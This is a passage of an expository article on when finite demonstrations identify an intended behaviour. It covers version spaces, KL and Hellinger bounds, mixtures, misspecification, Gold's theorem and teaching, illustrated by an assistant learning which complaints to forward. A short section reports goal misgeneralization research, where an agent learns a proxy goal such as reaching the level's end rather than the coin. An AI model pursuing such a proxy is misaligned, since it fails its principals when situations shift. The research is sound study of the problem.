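# When finite demonstrations identify the intended behaviour among close alternatives

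## What does it mean for demonstrations to identify a behaviour?

Learning from demonstrations means inferring what someone wants from recorded examples of it. Engineers teach robots this way when they guide an arm through a task, and users of language models do something similar when they put a few worked examples before a request. The demonstrator does not have to write out a rule, which for many tasks nobody can do well. However, any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A sensible learner can dismiss the many far-fetched alternatives, but those that agree with the intended rule almost everywhere are harder to dismiss. Researchers in econometrics, statistics and machine learning have studied when data can distinguish such close alternatives, largely under different names.

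Suppose an assistant reads a manufacturer's complaints inbox and must learn which messages to forward to a human. The staff want it to forward reports of safety problems, but instead of telling it so, they give it old messages marked with whether they forwarded each one. In this inbox, people who report a safety problem are nearly always angry and nearly everyone else is calm, so "forward angry messages" fits the examples almost as well as the intended rule. A thousand messages might divide as follows.

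| Kind of message | Number | Safety rule | Anger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, reports a safety problem | 200 | forward | forward |
| Calm, reports a safety problem | 10 | forward | leave |
| Angry, about something else | 10 | leave | forward |
| Calm, about something else | 780 | leave | leave |

The two rules part ways on 20 messages, or 2%.

A *demonstration* is one message together with the staff's response, and the *intended behaviour* is the safety rule. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the assistant considers. Here it contains four: the safety rule, the anger rule, an "either" rule (forward anything that is angry or about safety) and a "both" rule (forward only angry reports about safety). A *neighbour* is a rule that agrees with the intended one on most of the situations demonstrated, and the other three rules are all neighbours. The *disagreement region* between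 the intended rule and a neighbour is the set of messages for which they prescribe different responses. For the anger rule, that region is the two middle rows of the table.

The assistant eliminates every rule that contradicts a demonstration. The remaining rules form the *version space*, the set of all rules h in the class with h(x) = y for every demonstration (x, y). Angry safety reports and calm delivery queries eliminate nothing, because all four rules handle them alike. If the staff forward a calm report of a loose battery cover, that eliminates the anger rule and the both-rule. It does not establish the safety rule, because the either-rule also remains. Eliminating the either-rule takes a different kind of message, such as a furious complaint about a late parcel that the staff do not forward.

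Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, say that examples identify a concept when the version space contains exactly one behaviour. They count two rules as the same behaviour if both give the same response to every possible input, since no example could separate them. Some of the literature defines the disagreement region more broadly. *Activized Learning* (2011), a study of learners that choose which labels to request, defines it as every input on which any two surviving candidates disagree. It credits the standard method of requesting labels in that region to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994). The definitions coincide when only two candidates remain.

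### How far apart two candidates are

The simplest measure of distance between two rules is the share of situations on which they differ, Pr(h(x) ≠ h′(x)), which *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) calls disagreement probability. The anger rule, the rival that comes to mind first, differs from the safety rule in 2% of situations. The either-rule and the both-rule are closer, each differing from the safety rule in only 1%.

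This measure is enough if the staff never make mistakes, but real demonstrators do, so a single contrary example can't refute a rule with certainty. Suppose the staff give the wrong response one time in ten. They then forward a calm safety report with probability 0.9 if they follow the safety rule and 0.1 if they follow the anger rule.

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two outcomes, it is the gap |p − q|, here 0.8. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the best possible test of which rule is at work errs with probability (1 − TV)/2, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes in a proof about human comparisons. For our calm report, this is 10%.

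*KL divergence* measures evidence instead. A forwarded report is nine times as probable under the safety rule as under the anger rule, which counts as ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats in favour of the safety rule (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). A report left alone counts as 2.2 nats against it. If the safety rule is the true one, the average is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. In general, for two outcomes,

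KL(P‖Q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where P is the true distribution. Swapping P and Q usually changes the answer, though in this symmetrical case it does not. If the staff never slipped, the KL divergence would be infinite, because the anger rule would make a forwarded calm report impossible.

KL divergence is convenient because it adds up across independent demonstrations. Ten of this kind give 17.6 nats, whereas total variation can never exceed 1. KL divergence also limits how accurate any method can be. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies a standard inequality showing that the two error probabilities of any test (accepting the rival when the truth holds, and the reverse) sum to at least half of e^(−KL), with KL taken over all the data.

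However, KL divergence shrinks faster than total variation. If the staff become so careless that the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, total variation falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and KL divergence from 1.76 nats to 0.02. For two-outcome responses, *Testing for Repeated Motifs and Hierarchical Structure in Stochastic Blockmodels* (2025) bounds KL divergence between 2 and 2/q times the square of the total variation, where q is the smaller of the two probabilities under the second distribution. When the total variation is small, halving it reduces the evidence from each demonstration to roughly a quarter.

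These figures assume that someone picked the message from the disagreement region. A message drawn at random from the inbox falls there 2% of the time, and otherwise carries no evidence. With a slip rate of one in ten, a random demonstration has a total variation distance of 0.016 and a KL divergence of 0.035 nats. The best guess after seeing it is wrong 49.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

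### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the assistant ends up with the anger rule. There are three quite different explanations.

One possibility is that the candidates were not *identifiable*. A behaviour is identifiable if it is the only candidate compatible with the full distribution of the data, so that unlimited data would rule out the others. Suppose the staff took their examples from a folder in which every safety report is angry and every other message is calm. All four rules then prescribe the same response to every message in it, so a million messages from that folder would not distinguish the rules any better than ten.

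The term goes back to Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), which separated this problem from the ordinary variability of finite samples by asking what one could infer from the exact distribution of the data. Its first example is a market in which supply and demand each follow a straight line that shifts at random, and the economist sees only prices and quantities. A prankster who knows the true equations multiplies the demand equation by 2/3 and the supply equation by 1/3, adds them, and presents the sum as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake one, so no amount of data can expose it. If rainfall affects supply but not demand, any fake demand equation made this way contains rainfall, which the model excludes from demand, so the true demand equation becomes identifiable. The supply equation is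 still not identifiable, and if rainfall turns out to have no effect on the harvest, neither is the demand equation. The calm safety report has the same role in the inbox as rainfall has in the market, because it changes what one rule prescribes but not what the other does.

Later writers have kept Koopmans's division. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, puts identification logically before estimation, because no method can determine a quantity if different values of it imply the same data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, say that identification concerns what can be learned and inference concerns how to learn it. Formally, they require each possible state of the observable data to correspond to exactly one value of the quantity sought.

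Identifiability depends on the hypothesis class. If the assistant had considered only two rules, "forward safety reports" and "forward nothing", the defective folder would have identified the safety rule. But the designer's assumption, rather than the data, would have excluded the anger rule. Koopmans acknowledged that the more a theory specifies in advance, the more can be inferred from the data, provided the theory is right.

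*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that a finished drawing leaves stroke order and direction open, so a robot that sees only finished drawings cannot learn them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot whose demonstrations do not settle how close it may move to a laptop. The distance may not matter to the user, or the user may not have been attending to it. Many methods assume that it does not matter, and treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature carries little weight. If the user was not paying attention, more demonstrations given in the same way would not help. The paper instead has the robot infer which features the user probably neglected, then ask for new demonstrations with attention on those.

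A different explanation is that there were too few demonstrations. The inbox contains messages in the disagreement region, but ten messages drawn at random miss it about 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured how this kind of ambiguity shrinks with more data, using an artificial world small enough to list every rule. In its simplest version, an input has seven attributes, each low, medium or high, and the true rule requires certain levels on up to three of them. A median of 1,013 rival rules still fitted after five demonstrations, 24 after twelve, and none after thirty. Several rules fit both when the data are too few and when the behaviour is non-identifiable, so the version space alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. More demonstrations of the same kind would help only in the first.

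The remaining explanation is that the data identified the intended behaviour and the learner still chose wrongly. Showing this requires ruling out the other two explanations, which few experiments do. Liu and colleagues checked whether each of their 48 sets of examples fit only one rule, and found that 47 did with 100 demonstrations and all 48 did with 200. Yet when they asked four language models to state the rule from these examples, the rate at which the models named exactly the relevant attributes was 0.00 to two decimal places, a failure that comes from the models rather than the data.

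A learner can also go wrong because of what its training rewards. Across the whole inbox, the anger rule gives the right response 98% of the time. A learner that requires a rule to fit every example rejects it at the first contrary one, but a learner that maximises its average score gains little by rejecting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, pursuing a proxy goal is approximately optimal if situations that separate it from the true goal are rare in training. The paper finds promise in training on the situations where the system falls furthest short of the best achievable score, which gives rare situations more weight than their frequency would.

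### Prediction and recovery

*Prediction* means giving correct outputs on new cases, and *recovery* means finding the rule of conduct that produced the data. Even after recovery, the goal behind the rule may stay hidden. A learner can achieve prediction well before recovery. After the staff forward that calm report about the battery cover, the safety rule and the either-rule are both still possible, but they give the same output for 990 messages in 1,000. The assistant can handle all 990 correctly without knowing which rule is right.

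In the artificial world of Liu and colleagues, it took a median of 7 to 21 demonstrations to settle the response to a single test input, depending on the type of rule, and 14 to 52 to settle the whole rule. For 82.4% of test inputs, the response was settled before the rule was. Liu and colleagues also note that settling the response to every possible input settles the rule, so the gap between predicting responses and recovering the rule comes entirely from inputs that a test omits or rarely includes.

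That tells us when the distinction matters. While the inbox keeps its present mix, the anger rule misses 10 of 210 safety reports, which a busy office might never notice. Then the firm replaces free-form email with a web form, and people who fill in forms write calmly. Say that 150 of the 210 safety reports now arrive in a neutral tone. The anger rule misses all 150, and the disagreement region has grown from 2% of messages to 16%, though the assistant itself has not changed. (Calling the neighbour harmless before the change also assumes that rare errors are cheap. If one of the ten missed reports concerns a gas leak, 2% was already too much.)

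The best-known case of this kind comes from a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end learned to reach it reliably. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" called for the same actions on these levels, so the training score could not have shown which goal the agent had learned. The agent could still get through levels that broke this pattern, but its apparent goal of collecting coins did not carry over.

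### One intention or several

So far, all the demonstrations have come from one rule, and the learner has had a list of candidates to test. Classical hypothesis testing covers this setting of *known candidates*.

Real records often come from several people. Suppose that half the staff follow the safety rule and half the anger rule, that messages reach them at random, and that nobody noted who handled which message. The record is then a *mixture*, meaning data from several sources with hidden labels, and each source is a *component*. The learner has to discover the components, and single responses may not be enough to do so. In the pooled record, staff forward half of the calm safety reports and half of the angry messages about other things. The proportions would be exactly the same if half the staff followed the either-rule and half the both-rule, or if one person tossed a coin over every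 message in the two middle rows. The learner therefore can't distinguish these three cases from pooled messages, however many there are.

Grouping the logged messages by employee, still without names or intentions, makes it possible to distinguish an office of safety-rule and anger-rule people from one of either-rule and both-rule people. The difference shows in employees who handled one calm safety report and one angry message about a parcel. In the first office, each of them forwarded exactly one of the two messages, while in the second, each forwarded both or neither.

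Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, work in this grouped setting. They call a mixture identifiable if no other mixture with the same number of components or fewer yields the same distribution of data. They note that research on ungrouped observations has tended to establish identifiability by making assumptions about the components, for instance that each follows a bell curve. They make no such assumptions, but require each group to have a minimum size that depends on the number of components.

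Results proved in one of these settings can fail badly in another. With known candidates and a single careful demonstrator, a forwarded calm report eliminates the anger rule. In a pooled record the same report rules nothing out, because a colleague following a different rule may have sent it. Adding up nats across messages would then give a confident answer about which single rule produced the record, when several may have. A theorem about bell-curve components does not apply to forward-or-leave responses. Vandermeulen and Scott's result assumes that the exact distribution of groups is known, so the firm cannot use it to decide how many employees to observe. Even a successful mixture analysis returns only a list of rules and the share of staff who follow each, which does not show which rule the firm intended. And if the firm strips the employee codes from its log to protect privacy, it turns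 grouped data into pooled data, and the grouped theorem no longer applies, however long the log is.

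## How many demonstrations does it take to rule out a known alternative?

Suppose the assistant has a list of candidate rules that includes the one the staff want, every member of staff follows that rule, and the assistant sees messages drawn at random from the inbox. The number of messages it needs to rule out the other candidates depends mostly on how rarely they disagree with the true rule. It can need far fewer if the messages are well chosen.

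### If the demonstrator never errs

Let q be the probability that a random demonstration falls in the disagreement region between the true rule and a rival. A single such demonstration eliminates the rival. The rival therefore survives n demonstrations only if all of them miss the region, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the assistant needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − q)).

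The anger rule differs from the safety rule on 2% of messages, so with δ = 5% it takes 149 demonstrations to rule out the alternative. Cutting the chance of failure fiftyfold, to one in a thousand, raises this only to 342. A rival that disagrees half as often takes about twice as many demonstrations to eliminate, because for small q the denominator is roughly q.

With M rivals, the chance that at least one survives all n demonstrations is at most the sum of their separate chances, M(1 − q)ⁿ. Applying this *union bound* changes ln(1/δ) in the formula to ln(M/δ).

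| Rivals | Share of situations where each differs from the true rule | Demonstrations for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 149 |
| 100 | 2% | 377 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 605 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row is the defective folder.

The union bound can overstate how many demonstrations are needed. If all 100 rivals go wrong on the same messages, the first such message eliminates them all, and 149 demonstrations are enough. The inbox example allows almost no such reduction, because eliminating all three neighbours takes two kinds of message, each 1% of the inbox. For 95% confidence, the union bound over the two kinds gives 368 messages and an exact calculation gives 366.

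### If the demonstrator sometimes errs

Now let the staff slip one time in ten again, so that the assistant has to weigh the evidence. Write P(y | x) for the probability of response y to message x if the staff follow the safety rule, and Q(y | x) if they follow the anger rule. The *likelihood ratio* of the whole record is

Lₙ = [P(y₁ | x₁) / Q(y₁ | x₁)] × … × [P(yₙ | xₙ) / Q(yₙ | xₙ)].

The probability that a given message arrives is the same under both rules, so it cancels. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each rule after the data is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by a total that both rules share. Dividing one by the other gives

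posterior odds = prior odds × Lₙ.

A message outside the disagreement region leaves Lₙ unchanged, whether or not the staff slipped. Inside the region, a response that fits the safety rule multiplies Lₙ by 9, and one that fits the anger rule divides it by 9. Suppose six of 300 messages fall in the region, and five of the six responses fit the safety rule. Then Lₙ = 9⁵/9 = 6,561. If the assistant started with even odds, the odds are now 6,561 to 1 in favour of the safety rule. If it started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the anger rule, they are now about 66 to 1 in favour of the safety rule.

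Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of n terms, and if the safety rule is true, the average term approaches KL(P‖Q). The evidence therefore grows roughly as n × KL(P‖Q), or 0.035n nats for random messages from this inbox. The prior adds a constant that does not depend on n. Overcoming prior odds of 100 to 1 against the safety rule takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 131 more messages on average. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, derive the same pattern for a language model that infers a task from examples in its prompt. The weight on wrong tasks falls exponentially at a rate set by the wrong task that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, while the prior from pretraining affects only a constant factor.

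Average evidence does not show how often the assistant will end up with the wrong rule. With even prior odds, the best test picks whichever rule gives the record the higher probability. It errs with a probability of half the sum, over all possible records, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so

error = ½ Σ min(P, Q) ≤ ½ Σ √(PQ) = ½ Bⁿ.

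B is the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, the sum of √(PQ) over the possible outcomes of one demonstration. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap, and the coefficients of independent demonstrations multiply. Chernoff's bound refines this by allowing unequal weights on P and Q in the geometric mean, but equal weights are best when the two rules are symmetric, as they are here.

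Inside the disagreement region the sum is 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, and elsewhere it is 1. So B = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992, and ½ × 0.992ⁿ falls to 5% at n = 287. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, since adding up the test's actual error probabilities gives 188. If staff never slip, the same target takes 114 demonstrations, which is below 149 because an assistant that has seen no deciding message can still guess, and is right half the time. Slips in one response out of ten are manageable, but staff who are wrong 45% of the time push the bound to about 23,000.

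When the learner doesn't need to be very sure, the number of demonstrations needed can depend on which candidate has the lower prior. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives an example with two candidates, where one forbids an event and the other gives it probability ε. Suppose one candidate has a small prior probability α, and the learner wants an error of α/10, a tenth of the error from always guessing the other. If the unlikely candidate allows the event, about 1/ε observations are enough, however small α is. If the unlikely candidate forbids the event, the learner needs about ln(1/α)/ε observations, because only a long run without the event can make that candidate credible.

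### The least that any method needs

A cleverer learner could not do much better. Le Cam's bound applies the formula for the best test's error, (1 − TV)/2, to the entire record. The total variation distance between whole records is awkward to compute, but it is at most √(1 − B²ⁿ). *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) lists an equivalent form of this inequality. An error of 5% requires a distance of 0.9, so B²ⁿ must be at most 0.19, which takes at least 104 messages. The true figure of 188 lies between this and the upper bound of 287.

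Both bounds depend on B. For even priors and small errors, Pensia and colleagues give the sample complexity as ln(1/δ)/(1 − B), up to a constant factor. The quantity 2(1 − B) is the *squared Hellinger distance*. For close candidates, it is a more dependable guide than KL divergence because it is never infinite.

With many candidates, the standard lower bound is Fano's inequality. If M candidates are equally likely, any method errs with probability

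error ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln M,

where I is the mutual information, the average number of nats that the record provides about which candidate is true. The learner starts with ln M nats of uncertainty and has to remove nearly all of it. Scarlett and Cevher show that n independent demonstrations provide at most nD nats, where D is the largest KL divergence from any candidate to a reference distribution of one's choice. Therefore

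n ≥ [(1 − δ) ln M − ln 2] / D.

Take the intended rule and 100 neighbours, each 2% away from it, with the same 10% slips. With the intended rule as the reference, D is 0.035 nats, and no method can bring the average error to 5% with fewer than 105 demonstrations. In the other direction, when the intended rule is true, the chance that some neighbour fits the record at least as well is at most 100 × Bⁿ, which reaches 5% at 947. The gap is wide, but both figures follow the same rule of thumb: the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by their separation. (Separation means KL divergence in the lower bound and 1 − B in the upper one.)

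Fano's inequality also limits how much choosing messages cleverly can help. A forward-or-leave response carries at most one bit, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely rules with 95% confidence takes at least nine responses. The inequality gives no useful bound for two candidates, because its right-hand side is never positive, and a common version gives none for three either. *Sub-Gaussian Error Bounds for Hypothesis Testing* (2021) gives an alternative bound for these small cases, based on the square root of n times the KL divergence.

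### When each demonstration is a long run

A demonstration may be a whole sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's walk across a room. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a learner that picks, from a finite class of policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the class contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's is at most

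2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies and n the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear. With 1,000 policies, 2,000 runs and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.01. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, it follows that the learner departs from the demonstrator at any step in no more than 4% of runs. This is a guarantee about prediction. Policies that differ only in rarer runs may all remain in contention, so the learner may not have recovered the right one. Nor can any method improve on the 1/n rate in general, since Foster and colleagues construct a task with just two policies in which every learner falls short by an amount proportional to 1/n, even if it may question the demonstrator as it goes.

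Demonstrator errors do far more harm in long runs than in single responses. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that acts wrongly at a known rate η and a learner that is meant to match what the demonstrator would do without the errors. In the worst case, the number of recorded runs needed grows like (1 − η)^(−H) for runs of H steps. The paper's upper bound contains the factor (1 − η)^(−(H+2)), which for η = 10% is 3.5 for ten steps and about 46,000 for a hundred. One wrong step can take the run somewhere a careful demonstrator would never go. At a 10% error rate, only about one run in 38,000 gets through a hundred steps without an error, so the recordings hardly ever show the later part of the task done properly. The growth becomes polynomial if the learner can query the demonstrator about what to do in situations the learner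 reaches by itself.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The demonstrator had a 20% chance of making an error at each step, and after its first error it got every later step wrong. A model trained to imitate the recorded runs learned nothing, even with more than a million of them. A model that queried the same demonstrator during its own best attempts reached perfect accuracy.

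Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how often the demonstrator errs. If it doesn't, the intended rule may not be identifiable. For example, staff who forward 40% of calm safety reports may be following the anger rule and erring on 40% of them, or following the safety rule and erring on 60%. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases. Sriraman and colleagues restore identifiability by limiting the errors, for a demonstrator whose intended action in each situation is fixed. If there are two possible responses and an error may always produce the wrong one, their condition amounts to an error rate below one half.

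### A case that can be counted exactly

The bounds above leave a gap between the number of demonstrations that is sufficient and the number that is necessary. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) gives a family of rules without this gap. The rules are linear over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The smallest finite field has only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0.

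Suppose a message has three yes-or-no attributes, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and staff forward it if it has an odd number of the attributes that count. The response is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ modulo 2, where each coefficient is 1 if its attribute counts and 0 if it doesn't. There are eight such rules. Let the true one be w = (1, 1, 0). The example (1, 0, 0) → 1 shows that w₁ = 1, and (0, 1, 1) → 1 shows that exactly one of w₂ and w₃ is 1. A third example, (1, 1, 1) → 0, rules out nothing more, because its input is the sum of the first two inputs and so its response must be the sum of their responses. Two rules, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), fit all three examples.

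What matters is the *rank* r of the inputs, which is how many remain after discarding each one that is a sum of earlier ones. With d coefficients over a field of Q elements, exactly Q^(d−r) rules survive, here 2^(3−2) = 2. If n inputs arrive uniformly at random, the probability that only the true rule survives is

(1 − Q^(−n)) × (1 − Q^(1−n)) × … × (1 − Q^(d−1−n))

for n ≥ d, and zero for smaller n. With three binary coefficients, three random examples identify the rule with probability 0.33, six with probability 0.89, and it takes eight to pass 0.95.

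Examples can settle a particular query before they identify the rule. In the worked example, both surviving rules answer 0 to (1, 1, 1) and 1 to (0, 1, 1), but they disagree about (0, 1, 0). Alpay and Alakkad prove that the examples settle a query exactly when it is a combination of the inputs already seen. The answer to (0, 0, 0) is always 0. For any other query, their formula gives a 0.59 probability that it is settled after three random examples and 0.94 after six. Liu and colleagues measured the same gap between prediction and recovery, but this setting is simple enough to work it out with algebra.

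The counts are small because any two of the eight rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. That makes q = 50%, and the union bound for seven rivals also gives eight examples. In the inbox case, the rivals differ on one or two messages in a hundred, so a learner needs many more examples.

### When the true rule is missing from the list

Suppose finally that the assistant's list does not contain the staff's rule at all. It considers rules A and B, and the staff follow C. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between A and B still adds up message by message, but its average is now

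KL(C‖B) − KL(C‖A).

If A is closer to C in KL divergence, this is positive, and the odds in favour of A grow without limit. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses this two-candidate case to explain Berk's 1966 theorem that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Maximum likelihood and other model-based procedures have the same target, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), so switching to one of them does not avoid this result.

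Suppose the inbox staff follow the safety rule with 10% slips, and the assistant considers only the anger rule and the both-rule. The both-rule is closer to what the staff do, at 0.018 nats per message against 0.035 for the anger rule. After 1,000 messages, the evidence for it over the anger rule averages 17.6 nats, or about 43 million to one. More data therefore makes the assistant more confident in a rule that wrongly leaves every calm safety report unforwarded. If the staff never slipped and the assistant allowed for no slips, the version space would soon be empty, and the assistant would know that its list was missing a rule. When it allows for slips, it can explain every forwarded calm safety report as one. To notice the problem, it would have to check whether slips are as common on calm safety reports as it assumes. It would find apparent slips on nine in ten of them instead of one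 in ten.

Sometimes there is no single closest candidate. The either-rule and the both-rule are equally far from the safety rule, so if the list contains only those two, the average evidence is zero and the odds fluctuate without settling. For infinite classes, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove convergence to the closest candidate and show how fast it happens, provided the class is not too large and enough prior weight lies near that candidate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which prior weight alone does not ensure convergence.

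The candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence need not be the most useful one. Suppose the staff follow the safety rule but slip 1% of the time, and the assistant has only two candidates, "always follow the safety rule" and "toss a coin for every message". The first is right 99% of the time, but it assigns zero probability to slips, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The assistant therefore switches to the coin toss at the first slip.

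A small minimum probability for every response would prevent that failure, but a milder form persists in long runs. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct cases with well-behaved probabilities in which the best available policy is within squared Hellinger distance ε² of the demonstrator, while the maximum-likelihood policy is at a distance of order Hε², which grows with the run length H until it reaches its maximum. A different estimator, using the same data, stays within a constant factor of the best policy's distance at any run length, but it requires an impractical search over the candidates. For one simple class of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can match it.

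## What can correct examples alone establish, and does choosing them help?

So far, the assistant has seen both the messages that staff forward and those they ignore. Many records contain few or no examples of what not to do. A folder of forwarded messages contains none that staff ignored, and recordings of careful drivers contain few crashes.

Suppose the assistant sees only forwarded messages, from staff who make no mistakes. A calm safety report still narrows the four rules to the safety rule and the either-rule, but if staff follow the safety rule, no further forwarded message can tell these two apart. Forwarded messages can eliminate a rule that permits too little, but not one that permits everything the intended rule does and more. A furious parcel complaint would have settled the matter, but staff didn't forward it, so it isn't in the folder.

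### Gold's theorem

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model of learning from correct examples only. A *language* here is any set of strings, such as the set of messages that a rule forwards. An adversary picks a language K from a known class and shows its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show each one. After every example the learner names a language. It *identifies K in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is always K. Nobody tells the learner whether it is right, and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a version of the theory in the proof-checking language Lean, stresses that the learner doesn't know when it has converged.

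*Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) states Gold's result that no learner can identify every language in the limit from correct examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose a learner identifies every finite language, and let the infinite language L have members a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. An adversary shows a₁ repeatedly until the learner guesses {a₁}, which it must eventually do because {a₁} could be the target language. The adversary then repeats a₂ until the learner guesses {a₁, a₂}, which it must do for the same reason, then moves to a₃, and so on. This process shows every member of L, so it is a valid presentation of L, but the learner returns to a finite guess infinitely often and never settles on L.

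The complete infinite list of examples would determine K, because different languages have different complete lists of members. The learner fails because it must commit to an answer at some finite stage, and the examples seen by then always fit a smaller language too. This differs from the problem of the defective folder, where two rules produce the same data forever.

The argument also works without finite languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version with arithmetic progressions. The adversary lists the integers from 0 upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up", then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", and so on. The record ends up covering all the integers, which is also a language in the class.

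Negative examples remove the difficulty. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* notes this for a chain of nested languages. In Gold's class, the learner can guess L until it sees a member of L labelled "not in K", and from then on guess the set of positive examples seen so far.

### Tell-tale sets

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which classes escape Gold's result. Each language L in the class needs a finite subset T, its *tell-tale*, such that no language L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. In other words, no smaller rival also contains the tell-tale. (If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a procedure that lists the tell-tales.)

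With tell-tales, the learner can guess the first language on its list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A language that lacks some member of K is ruled out when that member appears. A language that strictly contains K never qualifies, because its tell-tale includes a member outside K. The guess therefore settles on K. In Gold's class, L has no tell-tale, since every finite subset of L is a smaller language in the class.

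Each of the four inbox rules has a tell-tale, as does every member of any finite class. For the safety rule, one calm safety report is enough, because the both-rule would not forward it. The either-rule needs a calm safety report and an angry message about something else. The assistant can therefore always guess the strictest rule that fits. After the first calm safety report, it guesses the safety rule, and it changes that guess only if the folder also contains a parcel complaint.

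If staff follow the safety rule, this guess is correct, but the assistant reached it through a preference for strict rules, since the examples still fit the either-rule. If staff follow the either-rule, the assistant stays wrong until a parcel complaint appears, and there is no limit on how long that takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the same problem with two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. If a learner guarantees the right answer after t distinct examples, the adversary shows it t even-length strings, waits for its answer, and then declares that the other language was the correct one.

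The opposite preference, for broader rules, is worse. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, describe how a learner that takes the first consistent language on its list gets stuck if a larger language comes before the true one. Likewise, no forwarded message will correct an assistant that starts from the either-rule.

### When the examples are a random sample

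Gold's adversary can withhold a parcel complaint indefinitely, but random sampling doesn't selectively leave messages out. If staff followed the either-rule, one forwarded message in 22 would be an angry message about something else. The more forwarded messages we see without one of these, the less plausible the either-rule becomes.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, build this reasoning into a model of how people generalise. If examples come uniformly at random from a set of size |h|, each has probability 1/|h|, and n of them have probability 1/|h|ⁿ. When two sets both contain all the examples, the likelihood ratio in favour of the smaller one is

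(size of larger set / size of smaller set)ⁿ.

By the *size principle*, n random examples that fit two sets favour the smaller set by the ratio of their sizes raised to the power n. For sets of 100 and 110 items, that factor is 1.1ⁿ, so 31 examples turn even prior odds into odds of 19 to 1. The safety rule forwards 210 messages in 1,000 and the either-rule forwards 220, so reaching the same odds takes 64 forwarded messages. Staff forward that many out of about 305 arrivals. If every arrival were labelled, the assistant would need 299 for a 95% chance of eliminating the either-rule. Under random sampling, losing the negative examples therefore makes very little difference here.

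But this evidence depends entirely on the assumption of random sampling. If someone compiled the folder for a product recall and picked only safety reports from the forwarded pile, parcel complaints would be absent whichever rule staff follow. The true likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the folder would be no evidence against the either-rule. An assistant that assumes random sampling would still reach odds against that rule of 19 to 1 after 64 messages and about 11,000 to 1 after 200. If staff do follow the either-rule, the assistant becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more messages.

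Smaller departures matter too. If the ten extra items in the set of 110 appear in the record only a tenth as often as the others, each example favours the smaller set by a factor of 1.01 instead of 1.1, and reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes 296 examples rather than 31.

People seem to be partly sensitive to this. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made it explicit that examples were drawn at random from the set, but even then they did not follow it consistently.

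### Letting a teacher choose

A demonstrator who wants the learner to succeed can do much better than a random sample. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define a *teaching sequence* for a rule as a list of labelled examples that no other rule in the class fits. Any learner that sticks to consistent rules must then end up with the right one. This requirement excludes private codes, such as an agreement that showing the third message means "rule three". The *teaching dimension* of a class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever of its rules is hardest to teach:

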